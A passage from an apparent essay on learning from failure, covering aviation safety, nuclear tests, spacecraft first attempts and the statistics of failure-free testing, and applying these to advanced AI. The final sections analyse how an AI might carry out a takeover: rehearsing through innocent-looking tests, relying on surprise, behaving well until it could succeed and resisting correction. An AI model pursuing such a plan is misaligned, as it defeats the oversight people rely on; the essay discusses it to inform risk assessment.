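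Feedback also has to arrive in time. In a hotel shower with long pipes, the water changes temperature several seconds after the guest turns the tap, so an impatient guest keeps turning it and gets scalded.

### Acting on near misses

Leveson applies the same model to companies and regulators. They send down rules, budgets and training, and they get back inspection and incident reports. They too can be wrong about what is happening below them.

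The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier launches, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings in the booster rockets' joints and leaked past them. Engineers had also warned about how the rings would behave in cold weather. Leveson counts both as feedback that the organisation received and mishandled. Near misses are difficult partly because people can read them in two ways. The damaged rings showed that the joint was not working as designed, but every safe return also seemed to show that the shuttle could tolerate some damage.

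Even an organisation that learns the right lesson from a near miss may not share it. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of such mistakes from the whole American industry. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) describes near-miss reporting as enormously successful in providing feedback before accidents occur.

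### How flying became safe

Commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. The same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year, according to a book review by John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. They killed 394 people on board, 241 of them on Air India flight 171. One crash can greatly change a year's figures, so longer periods are more informative. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021 to 2025.

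Early aircraft builders flew a machine, repaired whatever went wrong and flew it again, an approach engineers call "fly-fix-fly". Leveson explains that they had little choice before anyone understood the science of flight. Before a new design carries passengers, engineers now analyse how it could fail, and they use wind tunnels and test pilots for experiments.

Crashes still reveal flaws that analysis missed. Two de Havilland Comets, among the first jet airliners, broke up in the early 1950s because cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the fuselage. The manufacturer's pressure tests had missed the weakness because they differed from real flights in important ways. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) traces the rounded windows of modern airliners to these accidents.

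Under international rules, the country responsible for an air accident investigation should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months if possible. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, with rates ranging from 81% in Russia and neighbouring countries to 19% in Africa. In November 2026, its safety director said that only about half of investigations lead to a published final report, according to Airways' *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026).

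African airlines also had the highest accident rate in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights, while North Asian airlines had the lowest, at 0.16. This doesn't prove that missing reports cause accidents, since a country that can't afford investigators may also be unable to afford good runways.

The industry also changes its designs slowly. Airliners have kept the same basic shape, a tube with swept-back wings, for over fifty years, as Spinardi and Slayton (2015) describe in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*. Manufacturers waited for decades of military experience before using electronic flight controls or large amounts of composite material, although both were expected to save fuel. The lessons of past crashes are often specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets in salty air, so a new design can make hundreds of them useless at once.

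### Downer's argument

Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) starts from the puzzle that airliners are more reliable than tests and calculations should be able to establish.

American regulators require each critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion flight hours on average. Showing this by testing a single system would take 114,000 years. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and use more than one. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

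Failures often aren't independent. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, discusses a DC-10 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems in 1989, when its tail engine burst and the fragments disabled them. Engineers had considered losing all three impossible. Suppose a part and its backup each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 100 million. But if one in a hundred failures of the part has a cause that also disables its backup, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher.

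Downer calls the pursuit of ever higher reliability a "march of nines". To raise reliability from 99.99% to 99.999%, engineers have to understand events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer argues that no test or model represents the world well enough for engineers to foresee the extraordinarily rare combinations of circumstances that occur once in a billion hours.

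Downer argues that regulators judge a new airliner's reliability from how often earlier airliners failed, rather than from its tests. They check that the new airliner is very similar to the earlier ones and expect it to do about as well. Manufacturers made airliners reliable by investigating failures for decades, fixing their causes, and changing little else.

Concorde didn't fly enough to reliably reveal rare faults. If every airliner in the world had a fault that caused one crash per million flights, the fault would show up about every nine days. Concorde made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years, so such a fault would have had a 5% chance of ever showing up. Concorde did crash once, in 2000, which Downer says made it about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is too few to measure a rate, but the record doesn't show that Concorde was as safe as its regulators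 had believed.

There were only about 400 nuclear reactors in 2011, of many different designs, and builders adapt even reactors of the same design to local conditions. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were from their own. Downer replies that if the accidents of other reactors are irrelevant, then so are their years of safe operation. By this argument, people who build a technology without a long record of similar machines cannot claim as much assurance of safety as aircraft builders can, however good their tests are.

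### Objections to Downer

Some historians of engineering think this sort of doubt has little practical importance. Edward Constant points out that "most of our stuff works most of the time", even though every test is imperfect. Downer agrees, but argues that small errors in a test matter much more when the claim is one failure in a billion hours than when it is one in a thousand.

Leveson gives investigation less of the credit. *Safety III* attributes aviation's success to careful design, inspection, training, regulation and near-miss reports, and says it would be "gross irresponsibility to base aviation safety on investigation of accidents". Investigations now get so much attention partly because the other measures have made accidents rare. This conflicts with Downer's view less than it seems to, because he also considers rigorous analysis vital and counts near misses as experience. They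 disagree about how safe analysis can make a new machine before it has a service record. The history of airliners can't easily settle this, because airliners have had both rigorous analysis and experience in service.

The Boeing 787 is a harder case for Downer. According to MIT Technology Review, it was the first airliner with a composite fuselage, and composites make up about half of its structure, compared with 12% in Boeing's previous jet. Many engineers considered this a radical change, yet the 787 flew for over 13 years before its first fatal crash, Air India flight 171. Downer answers that composites already had a long military record. But military aircraft fly far fewer hours under different conditions, so engineers must have relied heavily on tests and analysis to apply that experience. The reasoning could also be circular if people call a change small because it turned out well.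 As *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* points out, one group may consider an innovation mature while another does not.

Nuclear engineers may also have learned more from calculation than Downer allows. A review of *Safe Enough?*, a history by the US nuclear regulator's official historian, Tom Wellock, credits the gradual improvement in reactor safety largely to better estimates of risk. Such estimates can be useful even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten, because an engineer who finds that one pump accounts for half of the estimated risk still knows where to add a second pump.

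Reactors also have an advantage over aircraft because operators can shut a reactor down, whereas an aircraft can't stop in the air if its engines fail. If the operators fail to shut the reactor down, a strong building around it may contain the damage. People can therefore have some assurance of safety without knowing exactly how often the reactor will fail.

### Anticipating dangers and recovering from them

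The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies put too much effort into preventing dangers they could only imagine. *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. A town that spends all its money on flood walls has none left to deal with a fire, while ambulances, radios and savings would help in either disaster.

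Wildavsky mainly criticised the rule that nobody may try anything new until they have shown it will do no harm, which he called "trial without error". People usually discover a technology's dangers by using it, so the rule stops them from getting the knowledge it requires. It also deprives them of inventions that would have made them safer. He did favour anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

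This is good advice about most new medicines and machines, because a society can survive its mistakes with them. It doesn't work for the catastrophes that Bostrom called existential risks, because resilience requires survivors who can recover. But Wildavsky's doubts about prediction apply to these catastrophes too, since people don't get better at foreseeing a disaster just because it would be too destructive to learn from.

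In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had already described a way to combine the two approaches. They examined how the United States had handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, and found a better record than they expected. In the successful cases, people first took precautions against the worst they could imagine, kept these in place while they experimented, and relaxed them as the evidence allowed.

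Genetic engineering is the clearest example. In the mid-1970s biologists feared that bacteria with added genes might escape and cause an epidemic. US rules issued in 1976 required sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Researchers then tested a bad case by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, and the government began to relax the rules in 1978.

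Nuclear power shows how this strategy can fail. The first American power reactors were small enough for regulators to expect the surrounding building to hold even if the fuel melted. In the 1960s companies began to order much larger reactors, and engineers could no longer be sure the building would hold, so regulators relied more on preventing a meltdown. But prevention protects people nearby only if engineers have thought of every way a meltdown could start. Morone and Woodhouse's strategy therefore requires a barrier, such as a building that can withstand a meltdown, that protects people even when engineers have misjudged the technology inside it.

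### Organisations that cannot afford an error

Some organisations seem to operate safely without trial and error. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described American air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers, where an error could be too serious to allow another trial. These organisations very rarely failed, although theories of organisation suggested that groups this large and busy should fail often.

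La Porte and Consolini found that these organisations work differently as pressure rises. On a quiet day, an aircraft carrier runs by rank and written procedure. When planes are landing about once a minute, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Air traffic controllers watch each other's screens when traffic is heavy and point out what a colleague may have missed. In emergencies, people take on roles they have practised.

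Such organisations reward people for reporting their own errors. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one problem quickly leads to the next. One of Perrow's examples began with trouble in an airliner's coffee maker and ended with the aircraft running off the runway, without landing flaps and with its brakes on fire. As Collins explains in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, "normal" means built into the system, not frequent.

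Perrow also argued that managers of complex, tightly coupled systems face a dilemma. They need strict central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, but they also need people on the spot who can improvise because the system is complex. Crews on the aircraft carriers that La Porte and Consolini studied seem to manage both by switching between the two. Perrow replied that good organisation can make accidents in such systems rarer but can't eliminate them, and that air traffic control is a less severe test than a nuclear plant. Controllers can keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

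The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft, believing that a war had started. An officer stopped them before they took off. Sagan also found that organisations often concealed or explained away their near misses, so they learned less than they could have.

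Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow can say of any safe system that its accident hasn't happened yet, and La Porte and Consolini chose organisations already known to be reliable. Those organisations also had plenty of practice, since controllers handle thousands of flights a day and carrier crews train for months before they deploy. Earlier crews had made many fatal errors, and in 1954 alone the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. The carriers are therefore good evidence that an organisation can become extremely reliable, but not that it can be extremely reliable from the start.

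### When feedback works

Feedback makes a technology safer if failures are visible, survivable, traceable to a cause, frequent enough to learn from, and followed by change. All five conditions are necessary.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for over two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which was supposed to mean the valve had closed. But the light was wired to the valve's power supply, not to the valve itself, so the operators couldn't tell from it that the valve was still open.

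Engineers can learn from a fatal plane crash because people outside the plane are left to recover the wreckage and change the design. Nobody could investigate and fix the failure in this way after permanently losing control to an AI.

Frequent and obvious failures can still be hard to explain. High-pressure steam boilers kept exploding in the first half of the nineteenth century, and safety devices didn't solve the problem because engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler. According to Leveson, accidents fell quickly only after engineers worked this out, well after 1850. A single accident can also have several explanations. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot near Cali, Colombia, typed "R" to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, including a hurried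 crew, poor training, and charts that used different codes from the computer. An investigator who stopped at the pilot's mistake would have left the other problems uncorrected.

Safe industries have fewer failures, so they have less to learn from unless they collect reports of near misses. Rapid change also reduces what an industry can learn. Leveson wrote in 2004 that turning a technical discovery into a product had taken about 30 years early in the twentieth century but now took two or three, and that the product might be obsolete in five. An AI model may have hundreds of millions of users, so its common failures show up quickly, but rare ones may not appear before a new model replaces it a few months later.

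People sometimes survive a failure and understand it, but still don't do enough to prevent another. The owners of the chemical plant at Bhopal were cutting maintenance and staff in the years before a leak there killed thousands of people in 1984, and the plant had already had a leak the year before. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing and the American regulator warned pilots, and Boeing began working on a fix, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. A second one crashed in March 2019 for much the same reason, bringing the death toll to 346. Five years later, part of the fuselage came off another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because workers had left out some bolts. Downer expects Boeing to fix the bolts, but worries that the company is losing the habits that made its aircraft reliable. The accident rate could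 take decades to show whether that is true.

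## Engineering that had to work the first time

Engineers could improve airliners after each crash, but with some projects they had only one chance. They couldn't send a mechanic to a telescope 1.5 million kilometres away, or try again after dropping a dud bomb full of rare uranium on an enemy. They had to get something complicated right without a full trial run. Some succeeded, though usually after far more testing than "first time" suggests.

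### The Hiroshima bomb and the Trinity test

The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another. Neither piece was large enough to explode alone, but the two together were. When an American crew dropped it on 6 August 1945, killing tens of thousands of people, nobody had ever set off a bomb of that type. A full test would have used up nearly all the enriched uranium the project had made.

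The builders had tested the parts. They had fired the gun many times with ordinary uranium, which can't explode in this way. Otto Frisch's group at Los Alamos had dropped a slug of enriched material through a hole in a larger stack of it, so that a chain reaction started and died within a fraction of a second. They could only estimate from theory how much energy a complete bomb would release before it blew itself apart, but the estimate didn't have to be very accurate. The bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and although less than one kilogram split, that was enough for an explosion equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT.

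Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, rates the gun as easy to design compared with the rest of the bomb programme. Separating the right kind of uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and engineers had plenty of room for trial and error in that work. They tried several methods at once, gave up on centrifuges, and learned only late in the war that running different methods one after another could save a lot of work. The step that nobody could rehearse was fairly simple, and it came at the end of a long process that people had corrected many times.

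The American programme also had to correct its theory. For two years it considered only a bomb that used slow neutrons. Ord explains that this bomb would have fizzled, because the heat would have pushed the uranium apart too early. British scientists pointed out the mistake and the solution, so nobody had to build a failed bomb to discover it.

Experience was a poor guide without the theory. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that Leahy was knowledgeable and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. But experience with ordinary explosives gave no reason to expect that two lumps of metal could destroy a city.

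The physicists had planned to use a gun for plutonium as well. In 1944 they measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off too many neutrons of its own, which would start the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. They switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. This was much harder, since an uneven squeeze would spoil the bomb, and they didn't trust their calculations enough to use it untested. Before the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 they bet on how powerful the explosion would be, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The explosion was equivalent to a little over 20,000 tons.

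The same people therefore insisted on testing a complicated design but not a simple one. An AI with only one chance would also have good reason to choose simple methods, if it had any that were powerful enough.

### Apollo 11 and the James Webb telescope

The first crewed Moon landing, in July 1969, followed missions that had already tested most of its stages. Five robotic Surveyors had landed softly on the Moon. Apollo 8 had carried a crew around it, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10's crew had flown the lander to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and back. That left the last 15 kilometres, the touchdown and the take-off. The programme had also failed on the ground in 1967, when a fire killed three astronauts during a practice countdown and NASA had to redesign the spacecraft.

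The landing, the part that nobody had rehearsed, still brought surprises. The lander's computer became overloaded during the descent and raised a series of alarms, but its programmers had designed it to drop less urgent jobs and keep steering. Neil Armstrong then saw that the lander was heading for a field of boulders, flew past it, and landed with less than a minute of fuel left. Apollo 11 needed both its safety margins and a pilot who could correct the plan during the descent.

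The James Webb Space Telescope would operate too far away for astronauts to repair it. It was also too big for its rocket, so NASA launched it folded in December 2021, and it had to unfold in space. Engineers had counted 344 single points of failure, meaning parts or steps that could each ruin the mission by going wrong, and most of them were in the unfolding.

If each of the 344 had worked with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance of all working would have been 0.99^344, or about 3%. For a 95% chance that all would work, each could fail no more than about once in 6,700 tries. The engineers couldn't test every latch 6,700 times, so they relied on physics that they knew very precisely, thorough tests of each mechanism, and practice unfoldings of the actual telescope. Testing exposed problems before launch. The sunshield tore during a practice unfolding, and screws and washers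 came loose when engineers blasted the spacecraft with noise to imitate a launch. Partly because of such problems, the telescope was more than ten years late and cost about $10 billion.

Everything deployed correctly, but not entirely according to plan. At one point, the switches meant to confirm that the sunshield's cover had rolled up did not trigger. The controllers stopped, checked temperature readings and motion sensors, and concluded that the cover had moved and the switches were wrong. They could stop because the telescope would stay as it was while they checked, and nobody was trying to interfere with it.

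### The first Ariane 5

Webb launched on an Ariane 5, a European rocket model with an excellent record by then. The first Ariane 5, launched on 4 June 1996, veered off course after about 37 seconds, broke up and exploded.

The fault lay in two identical units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One function lined up the sensors before launch and kept running briefly after lift-off so that the Ariane 4's launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. The team used this feature once, in 1989. The function had no purpose on the Ariane 5, but the engineers left it in because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

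The Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster than the Ariane 4. A number related to that speed grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the program treated this as an error. Engineers had identified seven numbers that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing power, because they thought those values could never get that large, which was true of the Ariane 4.

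The backup didn't help, because it ran the same software and failed in the same way. Each unit shut down in response to the error, although nothing in it had broken, because its designers had expected only random hardware faults, which a working backup could cover. Apollo 11's computer, by contrast, kept running when it was overloaded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimate.

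This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. The engineers had tested the units rigorously for heat, vibration and the like, but never with the Ariane 5's flight path. They could have done so on the ground by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated signals, and the board found that this would have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real units in its full simulations, but dropped the idea in 1992.

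### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of the boat's 23 crew members died that September.

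For decades the standard explanation was that the designers had left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly treated the lithium-7 as inert, but it produced tritium too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this explanation of Bravo as an example of experts who understood the theory but built too narrow a model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives a similar account and adds that Romeo, a second bomb in the same series, reached 11 megatons, three times its predicted yield.

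That explanation now appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7. The rival laboratory at Livermore got similar results with its own programs. The story was believable because scientists did raise their estimate of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect another flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

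Bravo is a discouraging example of learning from failure. The scientists survived, had more instruments on Bravo than on any other test in the series, and went on to design bombs that worked. But seventy years later, their successors found that the usual account of the mistake was false, and few documents remain to show how people resolved the problem at the time.

The test did have a safety margin. In a message sent less than two weeks beforehand, the designers gave a most likely yield and a much higher upper limit (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013, *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*). The actual yield, 15 megatons, fell within that limit. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, assumed an even higher yield when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

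A safety margin for one hazard may not protect people from another that the planners misjudged. Here the margin covered the blast better than the fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders received too much radiation, and they reject the usual excuses that the wind differed from the forecast and that the yield was unexpectedly large. The wind was within about 10 degrees of the forecast at the heights that mattered. The extra yield made the fallout worse, but a bomb of the planned size would also have sent up an enormous cloud and contaminated the islands.

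### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

Manhattan Project scientists had already faced a question with much more at stake. Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the idea to Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division. Nobody could test it safely, since a positive result would have killed everyone.

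The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed something close to the worst. They compared the energy the reactions would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946. In a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, they say that the losses always exceed the gains, even with "rather extravagant assumptions" about nitrogen. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, shrinks as the air gets hotter, but it falls to about 1.6 only at more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. No bomb they were considering could heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature.

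In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe pointed out that the material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions must be less frequent there than in the star.

It is less clear how sure everyone felt. Nautilus cites a 1959 article in which Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, was willing to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe said that Compton had not seen the calculations and that the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. The 1946 paper gives a ratio of energies, not a probability, and ends by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. The air didn't burn, but that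 is little evidence that the risk was below three in a million, since even with a risk of one in ten it probably wouldn't have burned.

It is still reasonable to trust this calculation more than the prediction of Bravo's yield, because it was easier to get right. The bomb's designers had to describe a new and intricate machine accurately, and an error in either direction would have made their prediction wrong. The physicists studying ignition only had to establish which of two quantities was larger, and they could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. Bravo also shows how a limit can be more reliable than an estimate, since the yield was far above the designers' best guess but stayed below their upper limit.

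### How often first attempts succeed

Famous cases are a biased sample, so it helps to look at whole groups of similar attempts. Rockets are a good source because every launch is publicly recorded. Between 2006 and 2023, seven new US companies each made a first attempt to reach orbit with a small rocket: SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL and Relativity. All seven failed. If each had had an even chance of success, all seven would fail only once in 128 times. Rocket Lab's rocket was flying well, but safety officials ended the flight because faulty ground equipment had cut off its tracking data.

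Experienced builders have done much better. The Atlas V, Delta IV, Falcon 9, Antares, Space Launch System and Vulcan all reached orbit on their first flights between 2002 and 2024. Some of that experience came from failures. SpaceX lost three small rockets in a row before it flew the Falcon 9. But experienced builders can still fail on a first flight, as the Ariane 5 did despite coming from one of the most successful rocket programmes in the world. Japan's H3 also failed on its first flight, in 2023. SpaceX's Starship exploded on its first full flight that year, but the company had expected to lose some prototypes and learn from them.

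Landing on Mars is a harder test, because the air and gravity there differ from Earth's and a radio signal takes several minutes to arrive. A lander has to come down without human help. Five programmes have tried it for a first time:

| Programme | First attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Mars 2, 1971 | Crashed |
| United States | Viking 1, 1976 | Landed and worked for six years |
| British-led team | Beagle 2, 2003 | Reached the ground but never made contact |
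| European Space Agency | Schiaparelli, 2016 | Crashed |
| China | Zhurong, 2021 | Landed and worked |

Two successes in five attempts is too small a sample to give a reliable rate. The true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The Schiaparelli crash resembles the Ariane failure. A motion sensor briefly reached the top of its range, and the computer calculated that the lander was below ground level while it was still nearly four kilometres up. The computer released the parachute and soon switched off the engines.

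NASA has landed nine of its ten Mars landers, not counting two small probes that were meant to hit the ground hard. In 2012, a hovering platform lowered one of the nine, the Curiosity rover, to the surface on cables. Engineers had tested the parts of this system but could not test all of it together on Earth, and it worked the first time. But even very careful organisations make simple mistakes. NASA lost an orbiter at Mars in 1999 because, as Ord and colleagues recall, one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

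First attempts at difficult engineering succeed quite often, but not reliably, and beginners do worst. Complicated things can work the first time, as Webb and Curiosity did, but brilliance and care don't guarantee it, as the failure of the first Ariane 5 shows.

### What an attacker and a developer would have

The successes had several things in common. Their builders had an accurate theory of the things that mattered, or a margin wide enough to cover what the theory left out. They had tested the parts, and usually rehearsed the dangerous stages in similar conditions. In nearly every case nothing was working against them. An AI carrying out a catastrophic plan would have some of these advantages, and so would the people building the first AI that could overpower humanity:

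| What helped | An AI attacking humanity | Developers of the first AI that could win |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate theory | Good for machines, poor for how people would react | Poor for how a new system will behave |
| Tested parts | Yes, where the tests look innocent | Yes, on weaker systems and in simulated situations |
| Realistic rehearsal | Very little, since it would warn people | Very little, since a fully realistic test would give the AI a real chance to take over |
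| Margins | Wide if it can wait and use several methods | Wide if they limit what the AI can do, which makes it less useful |
| No opponent | Only until people notice | Only if the AI is not misaligned |

The attacker is in a weaker position than the engineers who built Webb, because people who learn of an attack change their behaviour, whereas a telescope's latches behave the same way at deployment as they did in the laboratory. The Hiroshima bomb is the closest of these cases to an attack by an AI, and surprise helped a great deal there. Japanese air defences let the bomber through because small groups of aircraft usually came only to take photographs or check the weather. An AI might also benefit from surprise, but its plan would probably need the surprise to last much longer than one morning.

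AI developers' weakest point is their theory. Webb's engineers could calculate how a latch would behave at minus 230 degrees, but AI developers mostly find out what a system does by running it. They seem closer to the Ariane engineers, who reused software that had always worked without testing it in the new conditions. An AI that behaves well while it is too weak to take over may behave differently once it could succeed. Developers can plan for the worst the system could plausibly do instead of what they expect it to do, as the Bravo designers did with partial success.

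In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence with launching a space probe, because engineers cannot bring a probe back to fix what they overlooked. Skilled and careful teams do lose spacecraft through small oversights, and an organisation's first try is especially risky. But the record of spaceflight doesn't support near-certain failure, since NASA has usually landed safely on Mars and none of the Webb telescope's 344 single points of failure failed.

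In one respect, the comparison makes AI developers' task look too easy. Engineers can often still send a probe new instructions, and it will carry them out without resisting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to resist correction, which would make alignment much harder than spaceflight. That may be right, but the history of space probes provides no evidence for this claim about AI behavior.

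## Estimating risk when failures cannot be observed

Rocket builders can estimate the risk of a first launch from dozens of first launches of other rockets. Nobody has a record of first attempts to run an AI that could overpower humanity, so its builders need another method. They could test the system many times without seeing a failure, or argue from what they know about the system that it won't fail. Engineers have studied both methods for decades, mostly for aircraft software, and have a good idea of how much each can show.

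### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If that is below 5%, a perfect run would have been a surprise, so a tester who sees one can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value the tester can't reject is the solution of

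(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant 30 times without getting ill can conclude only that the risk is below about 10% per meal.

Under this rule, a critical airliner system that must fail less than once in a billion hours needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That failure limit is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

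Testing many copies of a program at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make very rare failures practical to observe. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

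Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults appear early, so each later fix removes a rarer one. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, testing a command-and-control system for 12 times as long increased the time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testing done before the last change is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

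The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 300. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so teams working separately make mistakes on the same ones.

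Cars need less testing than aircraft because people accept more deaths on the road. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring a fatality rate that low to within 20% would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

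The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. An independent study of roughly 50 million of the company's miles found 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

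This is strong evidence, but Waymo collected it by carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had said that nobody could drive that far before putting the cars on sale, and nobody did. A robotaxi company can gather evidence while its cars are in service because a crash harms only a few people and the company can still correct the software afterwards.

AI developers can test much faster than carmakers because they can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Three million test conversations without a serious failure would put the failure rate below one in a million. A billion conversations with users could still include up to a thousand failures, which is tolerable if they are all bad advice but not if one is a takeover.

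### What the tests leave out

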